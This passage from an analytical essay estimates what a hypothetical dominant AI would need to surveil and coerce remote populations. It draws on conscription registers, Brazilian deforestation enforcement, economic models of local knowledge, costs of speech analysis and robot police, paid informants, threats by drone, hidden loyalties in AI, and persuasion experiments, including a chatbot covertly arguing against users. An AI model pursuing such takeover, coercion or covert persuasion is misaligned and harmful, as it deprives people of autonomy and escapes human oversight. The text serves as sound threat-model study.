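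They also argue that local officials inflate or hide threats to please their superiors, and misuse the tools they have. During the pandemic, an app gave each person in China a green, yellow or red health code that determined where they could go. In 2022, officials in Henan province turned codes red to stop bank customers from travelling to protest about their frozen savings. A Zhengzhou city inquiry found that 1,317 people were affected. The app had made no error, and it was very effective at stopping the customers. A dominant AI that ran the codes itself wouldn't depend on such officials, but it would still have to trust its own subsystems.

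People whom a government has wrongly restricted can also force it to retreat. Beijing dropped most of its pandemic controls within weeks of the protests against them in November 2022. False alarms create a dilemma for the autocrat because he needs some cooperation from the innocent people he flags. An AI that didn't need their cooperation could set the threshold as low as it liked. The 999,900 people would still suffer, but the AI might lose nothing as a result.

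Even a government that faces opposition may stop trying to tell people apart. Iran installed AI-driven cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, but Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the cameras stopped neither the women nor the mass protests of January 2026. The regime survived by shooting people, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

### Registers of men to conscript

AI is much better at confirming who someone is than at predicting what he will do. A conscription register requires only confirming identity, because the state knows whom it wants, usually healthy men of a certain age, and has to find them and get them to a barracks.

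While Ukraine was at war, a law that took effect in May 2024 gave men aged 18 to 60 sixty days to update their details in the military register. The defence ministry released an app called Reserve+ for the purpose. About 4.7 million people updated their details by the deadline, roughly two-thirds of them through the app.

Enforcement was less successful. In January 2026 Ukraine's new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told parliament that about 2 million people were wanted for avoiding mobilisation and about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave. The government said the army was mobilising roughly 30,000 people a month in 2025. At that rate, the army would need more than five years to mobilise everyone wanted for avoiding it, even if it recruited no one else.

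Missing information explains some of this, since the wanted list includes men who live abroad or whose recorded address is out of date. It can't explain the absent soldiers, because the army had their names, photographs, fingerprints in many cases, and the addresses of their families. The army didn't have enough police and courts to bring back so many people while fighting a war. From late 2024 it let soldiers return without punishment instead, and tens of thousands did.

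Corruption among recruitment officials also weakened enforcement. In August 2023 President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed every regional head of military recruitment after an investigation found widespread bribery. The government also didn't try to conscript everyone it could identify. It kept the minimum age for mobilisation at 25 despite American pressure to lower it, and in August 2025 it allowed men aged 18 to 22 to leave the country. More enforcers would have given it a larger army, but it would still have chosen not to conscript some men.

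Russia designed its online register of military summonses to need fewer people to enforce it. Under a 2023 law, a summons counts as delivered after seven days in the register, whether or not the man has read it. He may not leave the country, and if he still hasn't appeared after 20 days, he can lose the right to drive, borrow money or register property. The state withholds these rights instead of sending someone to his home, much as the ration shops in Jharkhand withheld rations.

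But the government repeatedly postponed the system, and by late 2025 it was using electronic summonses in only a few regions. It had other ways of finding soldiers. Several hundred thousand people left the country when it mobilised 300,000 men in 2022, and it has since preferred to pay volunteers. Officials reported that more than 400,000 people signed military contracts in 2025. The delays also had technical causes, but a government that wanted another mass mobilisation would probably have hurried. So Russia's experience doesn't show how well automatic penalties would work if a ruler used them on everyone.

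Myanmar's army had trouble even listing the people it could conscript. It began enforcing a conscription law in February 2024, after it had already lost control of large areas to armed opponents. Officials said then that about 14 million people were eligible, and the army planned to take around 5,000 at a time. In a census that October, enumerators counted about 32 million people, and the government had to estimate another 19 million, mostly in places enumerators couldn't safely enter. Ward and village administrators drew up many of the conscription lists, and resistance groups killed some administrators for doing so.

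In the earlier formula, *p* × *q* × *F*, Ukraine had a high *p* and a low *q* for its absent soldiers. In parts of Myanmar, *p* was low because *q* was low. Officials couldn't register people in districts where they themselves would be shot. A dominant AI would by definition have no armed rival to keep its census-takers out. It also might not want conscripts if it had machines to fight for it.

### Forest clearings seen from space

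A forest clearing stays where it was detected, unlike a person, who can leave their registered address. Since 2004 Brazil's space research institute, INPE, has used satellite images to alert the authorities to new clearings in the Amazon, through a system called DETER. Inspectors from the environmental agency, Ibama, can then go to the site, issue fines, seize equipment and place an embargo on the land.

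The satellite alerts helped reduce deforestation. The economists Juliano Assunção, Clarissa Gandour and Romero Rocha tested this using cloud cover, which hides clearings from the satellites. Where clouds had blocked the view more often, Ibama issued fewer fines, and people cleared more forest the following year. Annual deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell from about 27,800 square kilometres in 2004 to about 4,600 in 2012. Lower beef and soya prices in some of those years probably contributed, but enforcement seems to have been a large part of the cause.

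Even so, officials act on few of the alerts. MapBiomas, a network of Brazilian universities, companies and non-profit groups, compared nationwide alerts from 2019 to 2022 with Ibama's records. Ibama had imposed a fine or embargo for only 2 to 3 percent of them, though these covered about a tenth of the cleared area because inspectors concentrated on the largest sites. State agencies acted on others, and some clearing is legal, so the true rate of response to illegal clearing was higher, but still low.

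Staffing accounts for part of this. Ibama had about 1,300 inspectors in 2010 and about 700 in 2019, for a country larger than the European Union. MapBiomas confirmed about 61,000 clearings in 2024. If 700 inspectors had to visit them all, each would have had to make nearly 90 visits that year, many to sites days from a road, in addition to work on fishing, mining and wildlife.

Another part is poor information about who is responsible for the clearing. An alert gives Ibama only a location and a date. Brazil has a national register of rural properties, but landholders draw the boundaries themselves, and many have claimed public forest as their own. Even when Ibama fines the right person, appeals can last for years, and by most estimates it has collected well under a tenth of the value of its fines.

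Brazil also changed governments while the satellites kept working, which helps separate political will from the other two causes. President Jair Bolsonaro, who took office in 2019, dismissed the head of INPE after he defended the institute's deforestation figures. Bolsonaro's government also introduced conciliation hearings that almost stopped the processing of fines. Deforestation reached about 13,000 square kilometres in the year to July 2021. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva returned to the presidency in 2023 and revived enforcement, and by the year to July 2025 the figure had fallen to about 5,800. Officials had good alerts throughout, so poor information can't explain the rise. Changes in prices and landowners' expectations may explain some of both the rise and the fall.

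Ibama, Brazil's environmental agency, can partly replace inspectors by comparing satellite images with the property register and imposing embargoes without visiting. The owner then can't legally sell what the land produces, and banks are supposed to refuse him credit. An embargo works best on people who need banks and large buyers, and has little effect on someone who sells only to his neighbours. Cattle from embargoed land also still reach the market through other farms.

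With enough machines, a dominant AI could visit all 61,000 sites, and no landowner could delay it with appeals. The Brazilian record doesn't show whether it would want to. DETER would probably miss the farmer's land, because it is designed to report clearings of more than about 3 hectares and her two acres are only 0.8 hectares. INPE could lower the limit, but that would send more alerts to inspectors who already can't keep up.

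## Economic models of AI and local knowledge

Brazilian officials can learn from a satellite alert that someone has cleared a patch of forest, but not what the people there know about the land. Economists have argued for about a century over whether a central authority could ever gather this local knowledge. The debate was mostly about planned economies, but some economists now ask whether AI changes the answer.

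### Hayek's argument

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Hayek (1945) replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that if anyone had all the information, the rest would be a matter of logic, but that nobody does. Each person holds a few incomplete pieces, which often contradict one another.

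Hayek was concerned mainly with "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge that a steamer is about to leave half empty, rather than scientific knowledge, which a board of experts might well command. This local knowledge soon goes out of date. National output looks steady only because people adjust to small surprises every day, for example when one supplier steps in for another who has failed to deliver. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) describes this as a problem of both collecting knowledge and reacting to it in time, since a planner who learns about the steamer a day late can't use the information.

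Some of this knowledge also cannot be reported as statistics. A statistician produces a total by adding together things that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. For example, a count of two sacks of beans omits that one is in a farmer's house, where it can feed her children tonight, and the other is at the port.

Hayek concluded that decisions should be left to the "man on the spot". This person still needs some information about the rest of the world, which prices provide. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, though hardly any of them know about the mine.

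AI weakens some parts of this argument more than others. Software can record each sack separately instead of adding them together, and it can react within seconds. But someone or something still has to find out about the sack in the farmer's house, and a faster computer wouldn't stop her from understating her harvest. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) rejects the idea that central planning is impossible by definition, but lists measurement error, lost local knowledge and strategic reporting among the ways it could fail.

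Hayek's argument is also about how well an economy works, not whether a ruler can control it. Soviet officials, for example, got their grain even as farming collapsed.

### When control moves to the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, turn Hayek's argument into a model and ask how AI affects it. The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who each run a café and can put effort into learning what their neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify that effort, so how hard a manager tries depends on how much of the gain she expects to keep. If she owns the café, she can carry on alone after a quarrel with headquarters, whereas she is left with nothing if headquarters owns it. Ownership therefore lets her bargain for a larger share of the profits, which gives her a reason to learn.

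Two numbers determine who should own the cafés. The first, *λ*, is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. The second, *α*, is the share of her effort's value she could get without headquarters.

Suppose a little extra effort is worth 60 when a manager works with headquarters on her own café, and that *λ* = 1.8 and *α* = 0.2. The model divides gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. The manager therefore receives a sixth of what her effort adds in partnership with headquarters and half of what it adds when she works alone. She also gets a share of what all three produce together, but the table omits it because that share is the same whoever owns the cafés.

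| | Manager's reward if she owns her café | Manager's reward if headquarters owns both |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge stays with the managers | 60/6 + (0.2 × 60)/2 = 16 | 60/6 = 10 |
| AI can transfer it to headquarters | 60/6 + (0.2 × 60)/2 = 16 | (1.8 × 60)/6 = 18 |

The first row is Hayek's world. Headquarters can buy the second café, but without the other manager's knowledge the building is useless to it, so buying it adds nothing to this partnership. Local ownership is better because it gives managers more reason to learn and leaves headquarters with as much reason as before. In the second row, AI has turned the knowledge into something that headquarters can own along with the building. The gain from running both cafés together now outweighs what the managers lose in independence. In general, central ownership is better whenever

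*λ* > 1 + 3*α*,

which here means whenever *λ* is above 1.6. It can also be better below that level, because it gives headquarters more reason to make an effort of its own.

Software can make knowledge transferable by reading old paper records, learning an expert's habits from recordings of her work, or finding patterns that nobody had noticed. But this doesn't always require AI. The chiefs in Kananga passed on much of what they knew about taxpayers in half a day.

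AI's other effect is to let headquarters handle more information. Suppose there are *N* cafés and headquarters can process information about only *K* of them. The condition becomes

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés and *α* still at 0.2, a headquarters that can keep track of 20 cafés would need *λ* above 6. If *λ* is 1.8, the condition holds once headquarters can keep track of 67. These figures make the strong assumption that running two cafés together multiplies the value of effort by as much as running a hundred together.

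The farmer is a poor candidate for central control in this model. She eats most of what she grows, so she could obtain nearly all the value of her effort alone, and *α* is close to 1. Even if the AI could process everything, central control would require *λ* to be above 4 for two farms, or about 2 for a hundred. Its actual value is probably close to 1, since her beans hardly depend on what her neighbours plant. Irrigation is a better candidate, because each household's turn at the channel affects the next household's.

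But the parties in the model choose the ownership arrangement that gives them the largest total gain. A dominant AI wouldn't need the farmer's agreement, and it might not count her share as a gain.

### Evidence from shops

The early evidence comes mostly from American retailing. In the 1980s a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. The company's co-founder, Debbi Fields, said that a manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make one. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, and central staff decided what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest retailers' share of American retail sales rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. They add that firms which invest more in information technology tend to grow larger, mainly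 in sales rather than staff.

The industry figures are weaker evidence for the model than the two company histories, because a large firm can still leave many decisions to its shop managers, and retailers also grew through mergers and cheap imports. Mrs. Fields shows that a headquarters could take over local decisions with the software of forty years ago. But it sold a standard product through tills that recorded every sale, and the farmer's stall at the weekly market has no till.

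Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list conditions that favour local decisions:

- the case is rare, or someone's tastes are unusual, so there is little data to learn from;
- a decision can't wait for a message to travel to the centre and back, or the link is unreliable;
- something happens that nobody foresaw, and whoever is there needs the authority to act;
- laws or public preferences require a human to decide.

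They expect most of these to matter less as AI improves. A dominant AI could ignore the laws, and signals cross the world too quickly for the delay to affect bean planting. Losing the connection for a week during planting would be more serious, and would give the AI a reason to leave a machine in the valley that could act by itself. That would decentralise control without giving any of it to the farmer.

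### Tools for local decision-makers

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that the same technology could move control away from the centre. In a café chain, people at headquarters hold much of the knowledge that is hard to write down, such as an understanding of marketing and supply, while a manual already covers the local work. If AI can copy their knowledge, a café owner may no longer need a headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow in this direction, so the disagreement is partly about whose knowledge AI will copy first.

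Goldfarb adds that AI lets one person do work that used to take a department, and that it has spread quickly. By late 2024 about 40 percent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI. In online marketplaces, a central platform can already handle payments and deliveries while thousands of sellers make their own business decisions.

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, the slides for a talk on their paper, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) reply "maybe" and point to evidence that a single AI agent often outperforms a group of agents. This doesn't seem to answer the objection, because the evidence is about how to organise AI systems and has little bearing on whether a café owner with her own AI could compete with a chain.

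The reply has a different weakness when applied to a dominant AI. Goldfarb expects competition between AI developers to limit their power over users, but a dominant AI would have no competitors. Any adviser the farmer got on a phone would be the dominant AI's. She might run her farm much better with it and still have no way of knowing when its advice served someone else.

### When people stop learning

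In the café model, AI can move knowledge from one owner to another. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) examines whether people would keep producing knowledge.

In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how beans respond to late rain, and specific knowledge, such as how fast a farmer's bottom field drains. The specific knowledge is useless without the general. The farmer learns both by watching her field and trying things out. She does this for her own harvest, but her neighbours also benefit from the general knowledge, and nobody pays her for that.

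If an AI gives a farmer accurate advice about her own field, she sensibly spends less time studying it, and her harvests may improve. But she also adds less to what the village knows, and the village's existing knowledge becomes less useful as pests and weather change.

Let *X* measure how precise the village's general knowledge is, *f* what its people add in a season, and *d* how much the world changes. Next season's knowledge is then given by

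1/*X*<sub>next</sub> = 1/(*X* + *f*) + *d*.

If *d* = 0.1, a village with knowledge *X* = 5 has to add *f* = 5 every season to stay at that level, because 1/10 + 0.1 = 1/5. If AI advice cuts *f* to 2.5, knowledge falls to about 4.3 in the next season and would eventually settle at 3.9 if *f* stayed at 2.5. In the model it falls further, because people with less general knowledge gain less from studying their own fields, and so make even less effort.

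The decline in general knowledge stops above zero if a 1 percent smaller reward reduces effort by less than 4 percent. If effort falls by more than that, sufficiently accurate advice reduces general knowledge to zero, and then even excellent advice about drainage is worthless. People are best off with advice of moderate accuracy. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore suggest that a regulator might make the advice less accurate, or withhold it for a while so that people rebuild what they know.

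The threshold of 4 comes from the model's particular equations, and such a strong response seems extreme, since estimates of how much people's working hours respond to pay are usually below 1. Partial erosion therefore looks more plausible than collapse. Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as purely theoretical, though they cite evidence that programmers have posted less on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow since they began asking AI instead.

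The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. In an extension where it does, general knowledge never falls to zero, although more accurate AI advice still reduces it. AI can most easily produce reliable knowledge where a computer can check the answer, as in games and mathematical proofs. It could also test beans in trial plots, but each trial would take a season.

A centre that relies on local knowledge might therefore gain less over time from taking that knowledge over. Suppose forty households plant their beans on different days, and one discovers that early planting avoids a new pest. If an AI had told all forty to plant on the same day, neither they nor the AI would have found this out. The AI could vary its advice on purpose, but it would then knowingly give some families worse advice. An AI that didn't depend on the harvest could ignore this problem.

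The model divides society into islands that each pool their own knowledge. On an island that receives no AI advice, people would have as much reason to learn as before, though a small island has less knowledge to pool. Villages like the farmer's might then be among the last places where people still produce new knowledge about farming. An AI that wanted this knowledge would have a reason to leave them alone, or at least to ask questions without giving advice.

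### Whether AI still has to simplify

Any ruler who collects local knowledge also has to put it into a usable form. The officials James C. Scott describes used standard categories, which left most of it out. Kommers and colleagues think language models could make such categories less necessary. They use the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's distinction between thin description, which gives only the behaviour or a number, and thick description, which adds the context that gives it meaning. For example, "one idle strip" is a thin description of part of a farmer's land, while a thick description would explain that she promised the strip to her cousin and what people would think of her if she broke the promise.

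Kommers and colleagues propose making thick descriptions usable on a large scale by having a language model create and apply new categories for each situation, while human experts check a sample of the results.

Some advocates of AI in government would extend this idea to the law. A legal code can apply across a country because it is the same everywhere, but this also makes it fit many places badly, while village custom fits its own village but is no use elsewhere. With AI, lawmakers could set only a rule's purpose and essential limits, and software could work out the details with the people in each place. A water law might require only that no field dries out while another floods. The farmer's village could then keep the elder's rota, while the next village used something else.

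Sceptics reply that a language model's output is still a simplification. The model learns mostly from common cases, so it may misjudge an unusual one without any sign of doubt. Simplifications also benefit some people at the expense of others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators learned to blend good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for a better grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how. They could at least find out what the grades were, whereas someone who loses out because of an AI's summary may never learn what it omitted. Kommers and colleagues admit that their approach might only make standardisation harder to notice.

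The details a summary leaves out matter only if they would have changed the decision. A village elder also simplifies, and the village manages, so incompleteness alone does not show that an AI would decide badly. A reasonable test would be to give an AI a full account of a village's past land disputes, ask it to settle some new ones, and see whether the villagers found its rulings as acceptable as the elder's.

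The sceptics' argument is stronger when interests conflict. Even if the AI knew everything about the unploughed strip, including the cousin's hopes and the neighbours' need for somewhere to graze their goats, that knowledge wouldn't settle who should have the land. The elder or an AI could make the choice, but only the elder would then have to live among the people he had disappointed.

Kommers and colleagues warn that a state could use automated analysis of this kind to police what people think, as the state does with spies and informants in George Orwell's *1984*. An AI that could explain why the promise to the cousin mattered could also use that knowledge to make effective threats.

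### People outside the models

These models and proposals all assume contact between the AI and the people concerned. The café managers can already communicate with headquarters, and Acemoglu and colleagues assume that everyone receives equally accurate advice. A language model can write a thick description of the farmer's promise only if someone tells it about the promise or a device records it.

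The café model gives a rough idea of what happens when contact is missing. Take 100 villages, with *λ* = 1.8 and *α* = 0.2 as before, and suppose only 40 of them have a phone or a sensor that reports to the AI. However much computing power the AI has, *K* can't be more than 40. Running all 100 villages from the centre would be justified only if *λ* were above 3, but for the 40 connected villages alone it would only have to be above about 1.2. So in the model it is better to run those 40 centrally and leave the other 60 to themselves. How long that would last depends on the cost of connecting a village, which the model doesn't include.

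## What it would take to watch and act everywhere

In the café model, the centre leaves sixty villages to themselves because it can't hear from them. What would it cost a dominant AI to hear from them, and from everyone else? Bostrom gave an early answer in 2019. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that some future invention might let one person or a small group destroy a city. He thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so whatever the punishment, so a government would have to stop them beforehand.

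### A camera round every neck

Bostrom imagined a "freedom tag", worn round the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. The tag continuously uploads video and sound, and software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, an officer watches the feed and can speak to the wearer or send police or a drone. People may take it off only in places that have enough sensors of their own.

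Bostrom wrote that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world output if the system cost about $140 per person per year. The $140 figure was a price the system might fall to, given the trends in cameras, data transmission, storage and AI, rather than a total of what the parts cost. With today's 8.3 billion people, the system would cost about $1.2 trillion a year, still roughly 1 percent of world output.

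Bostrom chose the Orwellian name on purpose, and he told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". It describes what it would take to guard against such an invention. Coverage would have to be almost complete. If the system missed the 2 billion people who are offline, and one in a million of them wanted to destroy a city, 2,000 potential attackers would go unwatched. An AI that only had to collect taxes could tolerate much larger gaps.

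The thought experiment also assumes that people keep their tags charged, that they live within range of a network, and that somebody comes if they take the tag off. None of this is true in the farmer's valley. A better estimate has to include separate figures for analysing what people say, collecting it, and acting on it.

### Analysis

Students in the United States and Mexico who wore recorders for psychologists spoke about 16,000 words a day on average. Later recordings of a larger group suggest an average closer to 13,000. AI developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and three English words make about four tokens. At 16,000 words a day, a person produces about 7.8 million tokens a year. In late 2025, developers charged from about $0.05 per million tokens for small models to $5 for some of the most capable. At those prices, having an AI read everything a person says would cost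 between 39 cents and $39 a year.

Software has to turn the speech into text first, and this may cost more than reading it. At 150 words a minute, a person talks for about 650 hours a year. Commercial transcription cost roughly 4 to 36 cents an hour, or $26 to $234 per person a year. Transcription and reading together would cost $26 to $273 per person a year, or $0.2 trillion to $2.3 trillion for the whole world.

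Today's cost is probably lower, since these prices are a year old and the price of a fixed level of AI capability falls rapidly every year, as Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. An AI that owned the data centres would also pay only for chips, buildings and electricity. But many languages need more tokens per word than English, and some have no reliable transcription.

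A dominant AI would have enough chips to read the whole world's speech as people spoke. A model with 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, performs about 20 billion arithmetic operations for each token it reads. About 51,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip, could keep up with all that speech, based on the chip speed given in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025). The paper also cites a projection that the largest AI company will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by 2030.

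Reading with the judgement of a human expert would take much more computation. Davidson and colleagues estimate that if AI became as efficient as the brain, one company could run between 1 million and 10 billion AI workers by 2030. One million workers would each have 8,300 people to watch, while 10 billion would be enough to give everybody on earth a personal analyst. The range is so wide because researchers disagree about how much computation a human brain performs.

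### Collection

Analysis can't recover a conversation that nobody recorded. The cheapest way to record people who are offline would be to give them phones. According to World After Capital's *Informational Freedom*, which uses figures from about 2019, a capable smartphone cost less than $100 to make. If a small solar charger adds $20, one phone for every five offline people would cost $48 billion, and one for each person would cost $240 billion.

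Most of these people already live within range of a mobile network. About 250 million don't, and if they lived in villages of 300, there would be about 830,000 villages to connect. If a satellite link with its own power supply cost between $1,000 and $10,000 to install, connecting them all would cost $1 billion to $8 billion. That brings the total for the whole job to roughly $50 billion to $250 billion. This is a one-time cost, though the phones would need replacing every few years. The costs of the charger and the satellite link are assumptions, but even if they were several times higher, the total would be small compared with Bostrom's yearly budget.

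Video costs much more to send than sound. World After Capital gives a price of $0.10 per gigabyte in the most competitive markets. A continuous video stream of modest quality, at 1 megabit per second, uses about 3,900 gigabytes a year, which would cost $390 at that price. That is nearly three times what Bostrom allowed for everything. Continuous compressed sound would cost about $6, and sending only text transcribed on the phone would cost less than a cent. An AI could therefore afford to listen to everyone long before it could afford to watch them, unless the cameras did most of the analysis themselves.

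But the farmer could leave her phone behind when she visited her cousin. To stop her, the AI would need a person or device in the village to check that she carried it, and a way to punish her if she didn't. Listening through phones would therefore work on unwilling people only if the AI could also enforce a rule that they carry them.

### Enforcement

China has about 1.4 uniformed police officers for every 1,000 people, according to Pei's figures. That might be enough when most people obey, but the United States Army and Marine Corps' 2006 counterinsurgency manual gave 20 troops and police per 1,000 residents as a common minimum when they don't. This minimum is a rule of thumb drawn from past campaigns, and the evidence for it is thin.

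A machine could work longer hours than a police officer. Davidson and colleagues note that a year has almost five times as many hours as the average American works. They also cite an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to own and run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. If a robot could do an officer's job around the clock, the two ratios would imply the following for the whole world:

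| Ratio | Human enforcers | Robots | Yearly cost at $18 an hour | Yearly cost at $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 per 1,000 | 12 million | 2.4 million | $0.4 trillion | $21 billion |
| 20 per 1,000 | 166 million | 34 million | $5.4 trillion | $0.3 trillion |

A dominant AI could perhaps find the money for the robots, but manufacturers don't make enough of them. Industry analysts estimate that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. At that rate, even the smaller force would take about 185 years to build. Factories install more than half a million industrial robots a year, but most of those are fixed in place. Current humanoids also can't do the job. They can fold laundry and assemble boxes under good conditions, but climbing a muddy path, finding the right house and bringing back a man who doesn't want to come is much harder.

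Drones are much easier to get. Ukraine alone produced about 2 million in 2024, so a dominant AI could soon have enough to watch or kill people almost anywhere, though only for as long as the drones' batteries lasted. But a small drone can't dig up cassava, weigh a harvest or take a conscript to a barracks. The AI could use drones to threaten people into doing these things themselves, if it could tell whether they had obeyed.

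Enforcement therefore limits an AI's reach today more than analysis does, even though analysis might cost more per year. Companies are already building, in large numbers, the chips and data centres that analysis depends on, but ground robots that could replace police hardly exist.

### Machines that make machines

This limit could disappear quickly if machines built the machines. Binder estimates how fast the economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work. He uses the American input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today, building many more factories makes little sense because there would be nobody to staff them. An automated economy could build its own workers and reinvest most of its output, so Binder calculates that physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time.

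The start would be slower. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double, while robot production goes from "near zero" to tens of millions of units within a few years. At that pace, even the larger force in the table, 34 million robots, would take only a few years to build. If robot production instead doubled every year from its 2025 level, factories would have built the smaller force of 2.4 million after seven or eight years and the larger one after about eleven.

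Those years start when AI can do all the cognitive work that people do, and Binder argues that such an AI could also operate robots. His calculation doesn't test that claim. If the claim is wrong, the factories could build millions of robots that still couldn't arrest anyone. Some jobs might also be hard to automate. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before more workers were needed.

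His figures are more reliable for factories than for the farmer's valley. Input-output tables show how much steel and electricity making a robot takes, but not how to keep one working ten hours' walk from a road. The robots in his model mostly work in factories and on building sites, where other machines can repair them. A village robot would need its own charging station and a supply of parts. The most remote people would probably be the last to get one, even if robots were plentiful elsewhere.

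### Enforcers who can refuse

Human enforcers can refuse orders, and soldiers have often refused to help with coups. Davidson and colleagues argue that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and that this dependence spreads power through society. If AI systems loyal to a ruler replaced these people, he would no longer need anyone's agreement, and could even replace the supporters who helped him take power.

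Davidson and colleagues write about small groups seizing power in existing states, whereas a dominant AI would already have it. But their point about refusal still applies. If an AI ordered human police to burn the farmer's village, some might refuse, and others might warn her the night before. A constable who grew up nearby might even spare her an ordinary tax by falsely reporting that nobody was home. Robots with no relatives in the valley would not protect her in these ways, provided the AI really controlled them. Davidson and colleagues warn that developers could build hidden loyalties into AI systems, which might pass them on to the next generation. A defect like that could affect every robot at once, whereas human soldiers rarely all mutiny together.

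Officials also use discretion in smaller ways, and AI could take over these decisions. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes "artificial bureaucrats" that could exercise judgement in most government work. Agencies could then become centralised systems with few or no officials dealing with the public. Cheap monitoring could also lead to "perfect enforcement", where the authorities punish even the smallest offence.

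Tesla's self-driving software learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, which is illegal but which police often ignore. In 2022 the American road safety regulator made Tesla recall the software. The regulator could see every rolling stop, so drivers lost leeway that had depended on police ignoring the offence.

Bullock and colleagues think perfect enforcement might expose bad laws and lead governments to reform them. They also expect capable AI to consider context more than older automated systems do, so it might be fairer to people in unusual circumstances. Both outcomes are possible but depend on what the ruler wants. The chiefs in Kananga were more likely than state agents to exempt elderly and disabled owners. A dominant AI could apply this exemption more consistently than any chief. It could also abolish the exemption, and there would be no chiefs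 to grant it quietly.

Removing human discretion doesn't guarantee action, either. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that used AI to detect fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the flagged firms didn't exist, but the department acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for dealing with them. A fully automated government could avoid this failure by sending each flag straight to a machine that could act on it, but it would then act just as quickly on false alarms.

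### Paying a neighbour instead

A dominant AI could hire local people instead of waiting for robots, and it could pay them much less than a robot costs. Earlier rulers similarly used chiefs and landlords to reach people they couldn't govern directly.

A dominant AI could pay three people in a village of 300, about Pei's ratio of informants in China. If each earned as much as an average household in Kananga, about $1,270 a year, the three would cost roughly $3,800 a year. A robot working around the clock at $18 an hour would cost about $158,000 a year, and even at $1 an hour it would cost $8,800. Hiring three people for every 300 of the 2 billion who are offline would take 20 million helpers and about $25 billion a year. The helpers could also carry the phones, so the farmer wouldn't need one.

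The difficulty would be getting these helpers to tell the truth, for example about whether the harvest had failed. An AI could ask all three separately and compare their answers with images of the fields, and it would have time to do this in every village. If each lied independently one time in five, all three would lie together 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But in a village of 300, the helpers are probably cousins and could agree on a story beforehand.

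Threats have a similar weakness. To make the elder cooperate, an AI has to convince him that it will catch him if he lies and leave him alone if he tells the truth. He also has to fear the AI more than he fears his neighbours. If he informs on them, he still has to live in the village, and a drone overhead might not stop one of them from attacking him at night.

The elder might cooperate anyway if his family had a guaranteed income and he had no one else to work for. Many people in his position have worked for rulers who offered them much less. An AI could also make working for it less shameful by offering things that helped the whole village, such as a clinic.

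### How well AI persuades

An AI might persuade people instead of paying or threatening them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people exchanged text messages with a persuader without being told whether it was an AI or a human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had eight paid hours to prepare and earned more if they did well. On a 100-point scale, the debaters moved people's opinions on British policy by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

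In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

The AI seems to have won by writing more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words after about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A person or an AI would take about two minutes to say 294 words aloud, so much of the AI's advantage might disappear with people who have to listen instead of read. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text conversations with strangers, whereas the farmer has known her elder for forty years.

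Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

In ordinary use, most people may never have such a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted. This shifted support by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance on that measure, though a broader scale showed a small effect. A single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly shifted support by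 21 points.

The quiet version raised the subject in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw it do so. Those who did were hardly more persuaded, and users were more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues had told it to be restrained, so a bolder chatbot might have had more effect, though it would have been easier to notice. A company that tried this could lose customers to a rival. A dominant AI would have no rival, but this method still couldn't reach people who never use an app.

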